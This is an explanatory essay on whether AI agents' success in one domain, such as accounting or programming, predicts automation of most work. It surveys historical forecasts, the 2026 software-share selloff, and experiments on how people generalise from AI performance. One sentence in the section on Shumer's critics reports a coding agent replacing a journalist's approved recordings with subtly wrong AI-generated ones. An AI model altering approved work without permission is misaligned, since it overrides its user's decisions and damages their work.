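# Does AI success in one kind of work predict the automation of all work?

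## The inference and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some kinds of paid work about as well as professionals do. Computer programming is the usual example. Many observers take such a success as a sign that most other work will soon follow. Whether this extrapolation from one kind of work to many others is sound depends a good deal on which work comes first, which other work is in question, and what "follow" means.

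Closing a company's books at the end of each month illustrates these choices. Accountants compare the bank statement with the company's ledger and explain every difference (reconciliation), enter bills and invoices, work out why spending departed from the budget (variance analysis), and record costs incurred but not yet paid (accruals). *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on such work, using invented companies whose files contain deliberate contradictions. The models tested in mid-2026 could not do it reliably, though stronger ones have come out since. Suppose that an AI system now closes one company's books every month, and that experienced accountants rate its work at least as good as a colleague's in blind comparisons.

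How much that would show about lawyers, designers, managers and nurses depends on how similar their work is. A lawyer who reviews contracts also checks long documents against written rules and looks for contradictions, but a contract doesn't have two columns whose totals must match. A designer also works on a computer, but whether a logo is good depends partly on what the client likes. Managers spend much of the day with other people and may wait a year to learn whether a decision was right. A nurse's work includes physical tasks, such as turning a patient over in bed.

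### What the words cover

The system in the example is an *agent*: an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as files, browsers and programs, to finish a task. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and compare those of two leading developers. OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that the language model direct the process and choose its tools. A fixed program that posts the office rent on the first of every month might meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Anthropic's, and its success would be no evidence about whether AI can do lawyers' work. An agent is also more than its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the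 model. The accounting agent succeeds partly because of its scaffolding, such as its link to the company's accounting software, and someone would have to build the equivalent for a hospital ward.

A *domain* is a kind of work with its own tasks, tools and standards, such as accounting, law or software. A *demonstration* is a public result or deployment in which an agent completes real work in one domain at or near human level. Both a demanding test and work for a paying customer count, but they are not equally good evidence. For example, the companies that Benchek and colleagues invented are fixed at one month-end, while at a real company a supplier may send the same invoice twice or a director may not have answered last week's email.

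People easily confuse tasks, jobs and sectors. A *task* is one piece of work, such as reconciling one bank account. A *job* is the bundle of tasks one person is responsible for, and a *sector* is a group of employers and the jobs in it. "The agent can do the monthly accounts" is a claim about a handful of tasks, while "The agent can do an accountant's job" is a much larger claim. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, people in the occupation also compute taxes, look for signs of fraud, advise on cutting costs and explain their findings face to face, and publicly traded companies need a licensed accountant's signature on their annual and quarterly reports. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, makes the same distinction in *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. A professor teaches, does research, supports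 students and fills out annual reports, and Mollick argues that an AI that takes over one of these tasks changes the professor's work without replacing the professor.

The claim changes again if "job" is replaced with "sector". The United States had about 1.6 million accountants and auditors in 2024, and only 23% of them worked in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services. The rest worked for governments, banks, head offices and many other employers. An agent that took over the whole domain of accounting would therefore affect almost every sector but leave most of the work in most of those sectors unchanged.

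*Human level* means that qualified judges rate the output at least as good as a competent professional's on the same task. This definition doesn't specify how often the agent must meet that standard. Benchek and colleagues measure separately whether a model gets a task fully right at least once in eight attempts and whether it does so in all eight. An agent could do very well on the first measure but so poorly on the second that it would be of little use to a company that closes its books every month. Their main score gives partial credit for the share of requirements an answer meets. This is reasonable for ranking models, but accounts that meet nine requirements in ten may still show the wrong profit.

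*General automation*, finally, means AI doing most paid work, including physical work, in most domains without a person completing or correcting it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams*, from the British professional body for accountants ICAEW, describes an agent that matches thousands of invoices to purchase orders and receipts, while an accountant clears the mismatches. This may turn days of work into minutes, and companies that adopt it may well need fewer accountants. But it would not count as general automation even if every company adopted it, because a person still completes the work.

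### The argument in four steps

With these terms fixed, the inference looks like this:

1. The agent does the work of one domain at human level.
2. What made it succeed is general, and not peculiar to that domain.
3. Agents will therefore soon reach the same level in other domains.
4. Once agents reach that level on tasks, employers automate the work.

The accounting example does not fully support step 1, since the monthly close is only part of accounting. A careful version would begin with "some of the work of one domain", and the remaining steps would then have to support a broader generalization.

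Step 2 is a claim about why the agent succeeds. It may succeed because it can read almost any document, reason about it and keep a long piece of work on course, which are abilities that lawyers and managers also need. Or it may succeed because bookkeeping has written rules and answers that are easy to check, and because a developer spent a year and a lot of money on ledgers in particular. Most of the disagreement over the extrapolation starts with the question of which explanation is right. Watching the agent close another set of books will not answer it, because the demonstration looks the same in either case.

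Step 3 adds a claim about timing. A general ability could exist and still take a long time to show up in a domain where the necessary information isn't written down or nobody has built the tools. "Soon" also needs a measure, and a common one is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Step 4 moves from what agents can do to what employers have them do. Even if an agent could draft the annual report as well as any accountant, the company would still need a licensed person to sign it. Licensing, cost, liability and clients' habits all affect what employers do, and none of them has much to do with how capable the model is.

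Because the steps form a chain, moderate doubts add up. For illustration, if someone accepts the demonstration and gives each of the remaining three steps an 80% chance of holding when the earlier steps hold, they should give the whole chain about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But a weak chain is not evidence against general automation. Robots might one day take over much of a nurse's work through advances in robotics unrelated to bookkeeping, and then the conclusion would be true even though the argument for it was bad.

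### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Judging step 2 requires a rough understanding of how developers make this kind of model. In *pretraining*, a language model processes an enormous body of text on nearly every subject and learns to predict what comes next. Whenever a prediction is off, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The text includes court judgments and nursing textbooks as well as accounting manuals, so the model learns patterns from all of them.

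In *reinforcement learning*, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The score can come from human preferences. On a *verifiable task*, one whose result can be checked easily and reliably, it can come from a program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives mathematics and code as the typical uses of automatic scoring. It would also suit parts of a monthly close, since a program can test whether two balances agree.

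If the accounting agent owes its success mainly to pretraining, step 2 looks fairly good, because the same pretraining also covered law and nursing. If it instead owes its success to many thousands of scored practice closes, the demonstration is weaker evidence about contracts, unless the practice also taught habits that are useful anywhere, such as checking a figure against its source. Real models go through both kinds of training, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

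### Resemblance and cause

There are two ways to infer from AI's success in accounting that it will succeed in other work, such as contract review. Extrapolation by *resemblance* is the inference that whatever worked for accounts should work for contracts, because contract review also consists of reading files, applying rules and producing a document. Extrapolation by *cause* is the inference that success in accounting helps to produce success in law.

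One way to separate the resemblance from the causal claim is to imagine that nobody had built the accounting agent. If only the resemblance holds, legal agents would still arrive at the same time, because the accounting agent showed what models could do but didn't make them more capable. If the causal claim holds, legal agents would arrive later or be worse.

Success in accounting could lead to the automation of other work in several ways. Training on accounts might improve the model's handling of contracts, an effect that researchers call *transfer*. Sales of the accounting agent might pay for the development of others. Or the agent's own work might speed up the building of better agents. Programming can contribute much more than accounting in this last way, because AI models and the tools around them are software. This is one reason a success in programming may count for more than an equally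 impressive success in bookkeeping.

The two routes also require different evidence. Testing a resemblance means comparing features of the domains, such as whether the work is digital, whether its rules are written down, and how quickly mistakes come to light. Testing a cause means looking for an effect, such as a model that gets better at contracts after training only on accounts. The two routes can also support different conclusions about the same occupation. Nursing hardly resembles bookkeeping, so the resemblance argument gives little reason to expect nurses' work to be automated. AI success in software could still lead to the automation of nursing if programming agents greatly sped up robotics research, but that argument has more steps that could be wrong.

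### Three strengths of conclusion

People who draw the inference also differ in how far they take it. The weakest conclusion is that agents will reach human level in *some other domains*. The accounting example supports this reasonably well, because some domains, such as payroll and insurance claims processing, involve similar records, similar rules and similarly checkable results.

A stronger conclusion covers *most computer work*, including work whose results are hard to check, such as a design, a legal strategy or a plan to reorganise a department. Mollick (2026) sets roughly this standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a much-disputed term, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. The definition explicitly excludes physical work, work with other people and most whole jobs,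 of which computer work is only one part. AI could therefore fully meet this standard and still be unable to do most jobs.

The strongest conclusion covers *all work*, including physical work. Automating the nurse's job would require machines that can lift, wash and inject safely, and patients who accept them. A language model with access to files and browsers provides none of this directly. Some writers move quickly through all three conclusions. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) goes from programming to law and medicine, then to anything on a screen, and eventually to physical work. Evidence for the first step does not automatically support the others.

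### Jaggedness

When a person does one difficult task well, others assume that the person can do many other tasks too. An employer who hires an accountant able to close a large company's books does not test whether the accountant can read a calendar. The same assumption is unsafe with AI, because it can do well on some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder. This unevenness relative to people is called *jaggedness*. *The Shape of AI*, from One Useful Thing, recounts that Mollick and several co-authors coined "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe strengths and weaknesses that did not match human intuitions about difficulty. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with helping to popularise the term.

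Jaggedness can occur within a domain as well as between domains. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error in the same space of tasks, where a small change in wording or format can turn success into failure. Even if average performance is very good, a user may be unable to tell in advance which tasks are safe to hand over. The accounting agent, for example, could reconcile accounts flawlessly for eleven months and then make a serious mistake in the twelfth, when the bank changes the layout of its statements.

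The failures have changed as models have improved. Mollick wrote in November 2026 that the jaggedness of the newest models no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts and has become harder to describe. The gaps Mollick still found were often in taste and judgment, and the model did not identify them unprompted.

Jaggedness mostly weakens the argument from resemblance. Two tasks that look alike to a person may differ in a way that greatly affects a model's performance, so people's sense of which domains are "like" accounting is a doubtful guide to where else a model will succeed. The same caution applies to pessimistic predictions. If an agent closes the books perfectly but fails at something a trainee would find easy, that failure is also poor evidence of how it will handle a contract.

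## Cases in which one success raised expectations of general automation

Since the first AI programs of the 1950s, people have taken one AI success as evidence that most work would be automated, and enough time has passed to check the older forecasts. The cases below are famous, often because a well-known person or company made a bold prediction. They can show how the inference goes right or wrong, but not how often, because nobody has a full list of such forecasts and people tend to forget the ones that came true without attracting much attention.

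### Early problem solvers and Watson

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, applied a single method to several kinds of puzzle. It compared the current position with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a move that would reduce it. Because the same method worked on both logic and puzzles, it seemed reasonable to draw a broad conclusion about what machines could do. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do".

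By 1985 machines were nowhere near that. The puzzles had few objects, fixed rules and a goal the program could check for. In larger problems the number of possible sequences of moves grows so quickly that a search runs out of time. A person also had to describe each problem in symbols before the program could start, and in office work that description is often most of the job. So the method was general, but only across small, well-defined problems that someone had already put into symbols.

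IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, beat two of the best players in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM announced that it would apply the technology to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston then spent about $62 million on a Watson-based system to advise cancer doctors, according to a University of Texas audit, and shelved the project without using it to treat patients. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health-data business.

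To win the quiz, Watson had to interpret puns and indirect wording on almost any subject. But a quiz clue contains everything a player needs, and its answer is short and already published somewhere. A patient's file may contain contradictions or lack a crucial test result, and specialists may disagree about the best treatment. The four-step argument fails at step 2 in Watson's case, because much of what made Watson succeed was specific to the quiz.

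### Radiologists

Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, overtook older methods of image recognition in 2012, partly through the work of Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto. At a conference there in 2016, Hinton said of the doctors who interpret medical scans, "People should stop training radiologists now," because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Most retellings omit his hedge, "It might be ten years", which appears in the fuller quotation in Inside Story, an Australian magazine.

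The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He now separates its prediction that AI will take over diagnosing from images from its advice about how many radiologists to train. The prediction fell within Hinton's expertise, but the number to train also depends on hospitals, insurers and patients. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton has since said his remark was only about image analysis.

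The prediction about the task did fairly well on tests. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared more than 700 radiology models. The advice did badly, as the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their average pay was $571,000 in 2025. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

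Mousa gives three explanations. First, the models did worse in hospitals than on tests. Most look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital. Earlier software for reading mammograms had also done well in trials, but in a study of 43 community clinics, the ones that adopted it performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

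The second explanation is legal. Software that works without a doctor must meet a much higher standard for FDA clearance, and many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading.

Third, reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching. That study is old and small, and it may not describe radiologists who now read scans from home all day. Demand can also rise when scans take less time to read. After a Canadian hospital replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, its radiologists read each scan faster, but doctors ordered so many more scans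 that no radiologist there lost a job.

A general-purpose model could remove much of the first obstacle, since one model could handle many findings. But it wouldn't change the insurance contracts or talk to the surgeon. Some managers think those barriers are now the main protection for radiologists' jobs. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace a great many radiologists today. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this claim.

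Radiologists looked like the profession most exposed to AI, and they are thriving. Gans thinks this should raise confidence that AI will not displace people in general. That follows only if radiologists were as exposed as they looked. If licensing and insurance protected them, their survival is weak evidence that copywriters and programmers, who need no licence to work, are safe.

### Language models

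Forecasters have also expected too little of AI. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. After seeing a few examples, it could write passable articles, translate, and do arithmetic with small numbers. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that year, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that making such models larger would keep producing new and more general abilities, while many researchers thought a system that only predicted text would never reason.

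AI improved quickly at programming, though it needed extra training. In 2021, OpenAI tested its models on 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 solved none, while Codex, a version trained further on public code, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both saying that AI had written most of the code behind their newest models.

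In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Models could then solve about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils.

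The wide extrapolation was right in this case, but the new domains were favourable because the internet is full of code and worked mathematics, and a program can check many of the answers. The spread from text to programming is therefore better evidence about other written, checkable work than about nursing or management.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, thought the failed forecasts shared a mistake. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuous path towards full intelligence since its first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress towards that goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making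 progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey would get steadily higher, but only until it reached the top of the tree.

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, explained why the next steps would be harder, using the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box. A reader understands that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine all the facts like this that a translator uses. In 1966 a committee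 advising the US government saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon, and most of the funding stopped.

Current language models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, using knowledge learned from enormous amounts of text. This method has almost nothing in common with the six rules. Dostert's forecast came true about half a century late and by a different method than he expected. Bar-Hillel was right that adding rules would not be enough, but wrong to conclude that machines could never acquire the necessary knowledge.

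Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, updated Dreyfus's point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of her four fallacies is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of systems that people hailed as first steps include Watson, GPT-3 and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Mitchell argues that the recurring obstacle along this supposed continuum was common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words.

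GPT-3 is more general than the other two systems, and the main reply to Dreyfus and Mitchell starts from that difference. Deep Blue's engineers built it for chess. It could not play draughts or read a contract, and moving to another domain meant starting largely from scratch. A current model that writes software can also read a contract, plan a marketing campaign or explain a scan without new training. In the monkey comparison, the older systems were each at the top of one tree, while a language model is already partway up most of them. People can therefore test directly whether it can do a second kind of work.

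The use of the same system across domains is a good reply to the claim that success in one domain shows nothing about others. It is a weaker reply to the worry about the most advanced work, because a model may write a first draft in every profession and still get stuck, in some of them, on a part of the work that no test measures. The events of 2026 all involve general-purpose models, so they come closer than Watson or CheXNet to testing the inference from one success to general automation as people make it today.

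### The fall in software shares

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Cowork, its agent for office work (date from Axios, *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*, 2026). A plug-in bundles instructions, connections to a company's data, and ready-made commands, so that the same model works as a specialist. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, the legal one reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance. Others cover sales, finance, marketing and customer support. Anthropic offered the feature as a "research preview" and published no comparison with professionals' work. Nobody had shown that the results were at human level, so the release was not a demonstration by the definition used here.

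Investors reacted to an Anthropic AI tool as if it could automate work across several industries. On Tuesday 3 February, shares in software, financial services and asset management lost $285 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell 16% that day, its worst fall on record. Over the week, 164 companies in the same three sectors lost $611 billion, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported.

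The larger figure of $1 trillion in many accounts refers to losses in the S&P 500 software and services index, which tracks large American companies in the industry. Reuters journalists Singh and Ahmed wrote on 5 February that the index had lost about that much since 28 January. That was two days before the plug-ins came out, so at least some of the loss must have had other causes.

Investors often sold because they expected AI's success in one profession to be repeated in others. In a note quoted in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026), Jackson Ader of the investment bank KeyBanc argued that legal work had come first and that sales, marketing or finance might be next. Ford and Reinicke describe the legal tool as unremarkable on its own. Investors took it seriously because Anthropic's coding tools had changed how companies develop software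 over the previous year, and the plug-ins seemed to bring the same change to the next profession.

Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan objected to a different step. In Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026), he calls it an "illogical leap" to go from a personal productivity tool to expecting every company to write its own replacement for all the important software it uses. Even if the tool works well, a company that used it to build a payroll system would have to maintain the system, secure it and answer for its mistakes. Ford and Reinicke note that, at the time, neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow, two of the largest suppliers of business software, had reported losing customers to AI.

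The software index kept falling until April, by which time it had lost more than 26% since late January. By 6 October it had recovered to 5% up for the year, its highest level since November 2025, and analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's annual earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6% (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). By late November, after a wider fall in technology shares, the sector was slightly down for the year again, the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *美股AI风向变了* (2026).

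Investors at first treated software as one exposed category, but during the uneven recovery they came to distinguish companies by what they sold. In about September, shares in Okta, which verifies the identity of users and increasingly of AI agents, were up 86% for the year. Shares in the tax-software company Intuit were down 48%, and those in Monday.com, whose tools for organising projects are fairly easy to imitate, were down 35%. *SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人*, by the Chinese business journalist 卜, reports these figures and quotes Ader as now finding the industry more resilient than expected.

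Both the fall and the recovery are weak evidence about automation. Share prices reflect expected profits, and a software company's profits can rise while its customers employ fewer people, or fall because customers build their own programs with AI. The episode does show how little it took for people to infer general automation from one success. It may also be too early to judge how the companies will fare. Brian Mulberry, a strategist whom Jose quotes, expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

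### Shumer's essay and its critics

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published "Something Big Is Happening" days after the fall in software shares. Kahn reports that it drew more than 55 million views on X within about a day. Shumer drew mostly on his own experience. He would describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and return to find the app built and tested, usually with no corrections needed. A few months earlier, the same work had needed constant guidance.

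From this, Shumer predicted that workers in "law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis, customer service" would soon go through what technology workers had gone through in the past year, when AI went from a helpful tool to something that did their job better than they did. Shumer said the people building the systems expected this to take one to five years. The original essay, as Kahn quotes it, adds that less is more likely, but the shortened version in *Fortune* leaves this out.

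Shumer connects programming to the other professions by claiming that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work" and "gets better at everything simultaneously". The essay offers little support for this claim, which is step 2 of the argument, beyond the experience of the managing partner of a large law firm, who found that the models became noticeably more useful for legal work every couple of months. Shumer is more careful about step 4. He wrote that change would be slower in heavily regulated industries and in work that depends on long-standing trust, physical presence or a licensed person's signature.

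Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, replied to Shumer's piece a day after the magazine ran it. Kahn agreed that AI would transform office work by 2029 but thought programming was a poor guide to how that would happen. Bad code often fails to run, and an agent can test its program thousands of times, both during training and while it works. A compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, rejects bad code. Kahn wrote that there are "no compilers for law", meaning that no program can reject a bad contract in the same way. AI companies were instead paying millions for professionals to judge such work. Kahn also pointed out that the most enthusiastic users of coding agents worked alone or at new companies, without the old systems and compliance rules of a bank or a hospital.

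Kahn's argument from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, is weaker. Experts agreed with one another about the quality of the output only 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn concludes that automatic checks in many professions might be wrong a third of the time, which few companies could accept. But two lawyers can prefer different versions of a memo without either version being bad, and the grader disagreed with the experts only slightly more than they disagreed with each other. The figures show that quality is hard to score in these professions, though they are much weaker evidence of how often the work would do harm.

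Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, questioned Shumer's evidence of AI's success in coding. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus objects that Shumer gives no data on how often coding agents finish complex apps without errors. Shumer had cited time-horizon measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, without mentioning that they use a 50% success rate and cover only coding. Marcus also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose coding agent was sometimes perfect but once replaced her approved recordings of English sounds with AI-generated ones that were all subtly wrong.

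Marcus's point about reliability applied to the models of February 2026, which stronger ones have since replaced. His point about coverage does not depend on the date, because a trend in software tasks, however steep, measures only one domain. In a third reply, published in *Fortune*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) object mainly to Shumer's alarming tone and barely address the inference.

It is too early to score Shumer's forecast, which ranges from February 2027 to February 2031. The essay also said that the capability for "massive disruption" could arrive by the end of 2026, but Shumer did not specify what would count, so both sides will probably be able to claim they were right.

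### Clara Shih at Meta

Shumer worked largely alone, whereas Clara Shih saw agents used in a large organisation, as head of the Meta group that builds AI for businesses. She recounts in Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job* that agents changed how the company developed products in the autumn of 2025. Previously, one group interviewed users, another drew mock-ups, someone turned those into a requirements document, and several kinds of engineer built the product. With agents, one or two people could think up an idea, have AI generate a prototype and test it on real and simulated users, before a much smaller team built the final version.

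"I just imagined this amplifying across the economy," Shih said. Between the first success and that expectation, her group had come under pressure to deliver faster and had applied agents to marketing, distribution and privacy review. This cut work from ten days to minutes, with experts still checking the final output. She took down advertisements for entry-level jobs. In the spring of 2026 she left her post and founded the New Work Foundation, a non-profit that helps people at the start of their careers.

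Shih had therefore seen agents succeed in several kinds of work, while Shumer had mostly seen them succeed in one. But all of her examples came from Meta, a rich technology company with its own engineers and an unusual willingness to reorganise. They also fell short of general automation, since people still had the ideas and approved the results. She gives no figures for quality, and results at Meta as a whole were less impressive. Platformer's introduction to the interview cites a Reuters report that Mark Zuckerberg had planned to cut as much as 60% of the company in 2026 because of AI efficiencies, and that underperforming agents were among the reasons the plan failed.

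Other guests in the same interview series disagreed with her. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, thought mass disruption highly unlikely, and the labour economist Kathryn Ann Edwards doubted there would be a general loss of jobs. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, called replacing junior employees with AI one of the dumbest ideas he had ever heard. But Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the start-up Wabi, had stopped hiring junior engineers, and Amjad Masad said his company, Replit, had begun to replace large software contracts with programs it wrote itself. Replit sells an AI coding tool, so it had the skills and a commercial reason to try this before most companies.

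Much of this disagreement is about what employers do once agents can perform the tasks. Shih's own view on this is more mixed than the story of her conversion suggests. Following the economist David Autor, she argues that the effect on a job depends on which of its tasks AI takes over. If AI takes the routine tasks, people move on to harder work, as she expects radiologists to do. If it takes the expert tasks, the job may survive with lower pay, as happened to taxi drivers once satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets unnecessary. If it takes most of the tasks, as in translation and customer service, workers lose out directly.

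Shih could compare an earlier forecast of hers with the result only in customer service. At Salesforce she had led the launch of Agentforce, a platform for building agents, believing that it would free support staff for more complex problems. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, later said that it had let the company reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, and Shih now says that her hopeful prediction has "primarily not been true". By contrast, she expects there to be many more programmers, whose work set off most of the forecasts of 2026. She thinks they will take over legal, marketing and accounting work by setting up agents and checking the agents' output.

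## How people generalise from one success, and how far they should

Investors, Shumer and Shih all saw AI do some kinds of work and drew conclusions about others they had not seen it do. Experiments show that ordinary users generalise similarly on a smaller scale, in fairly regular patterns. Some of this is sensible. If AI's abilities in different domains tend to rise together, success in one is evidence about the others, and elementary probability can show how strong that evidence is.

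### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured the "human generalization function", which is how a person who sees an AI model answer one question forms a belief about how it will answer another. They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects from law and moral philosophy to arithmetic and logic puzzles.

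When the researchers paired questions at random in a pilot, most pairs didn't change people's estimates. The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those. The final 18,972 responses therefore overstate how often people generalise, but they are good evidence about where people do. Given the text of one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

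People generally do not treat one right answer as a sign that AI can do everything. They generalise from one question to others that seem related, such as from chemistry to metabolism. But a single exam answer is much weaker evidence than four hours of unattended programming, and nobody in the survey saw AI do anything like that.

A model's success on one question can mislead people about how it will do on a related one. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, but failed a nearly identical problem. It also worked out a quantity in economics but got a short sum with negative numbers wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

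Vafa and colleagues then simulated users who hand a question to a model only when they are confident enough that it will succeed. They compared eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. GPT-4 came first when users needed to be only 50% confident, but last when they needed to be 99% confident, because its good answers made people too sure it would get other questions right. However, the scores at the 99% level ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the simulation used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs and only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The result shows that a better model can be harder to judge, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was harder to judge than the other models.

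### Success at what people find hard

People also pay attention to how difficult a task looks. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. Its mistakes were almost unrelated to human difficulty, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including ones that nearly every adult solved.

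The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it, on average, about a 90% chance of getting the easiest problems right and a 65% chance on the hardest, so they overrated it on the easy problems and underrated it on the hard ones. A separate group of 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and revised their estimate of how it would do on a different, hard problem. A success on one of the hardest problems raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. This would be a good inference about a person, because someone who can solve a problem that most adults can't will nearly always be able to solve simpler ones. It was a mistake for ChatGPT 3.5, because how hard people found a problem did not predict whether the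 model would solve it.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this way of thinking leads to all-or-nothing decisions. Suppose a manager thinks AI has a single level of ability, and sees it beat people at one of two kinds of task. The manager must conclude that AI has more ability than people, and so will beat them at the other kind too. Such a manager will never settle on using AI for only one kind, even when that would be most profitable.

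The researchers tested this with two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. Participants made 60 practice choices between the AI and a person, saw the result of each, and then made a final decision. When the AI had a name and a humanlike presentation, 34% of participants gave it both sets and 55% chose the best policy. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% gave it both sets and 73% chose the best policy.

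The experiment that found this effect of presentation had only 117 participants. An earlier one with 309 also found less blanket use of the black box, but no increase in correct choices. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that many people in the earlier group had misjudged which set was harder. After enough practice with both kinds of problem, most people chose correctly even with the humanlike AI, but someone who reads about a coding agent gets no such practice with law or nursing.

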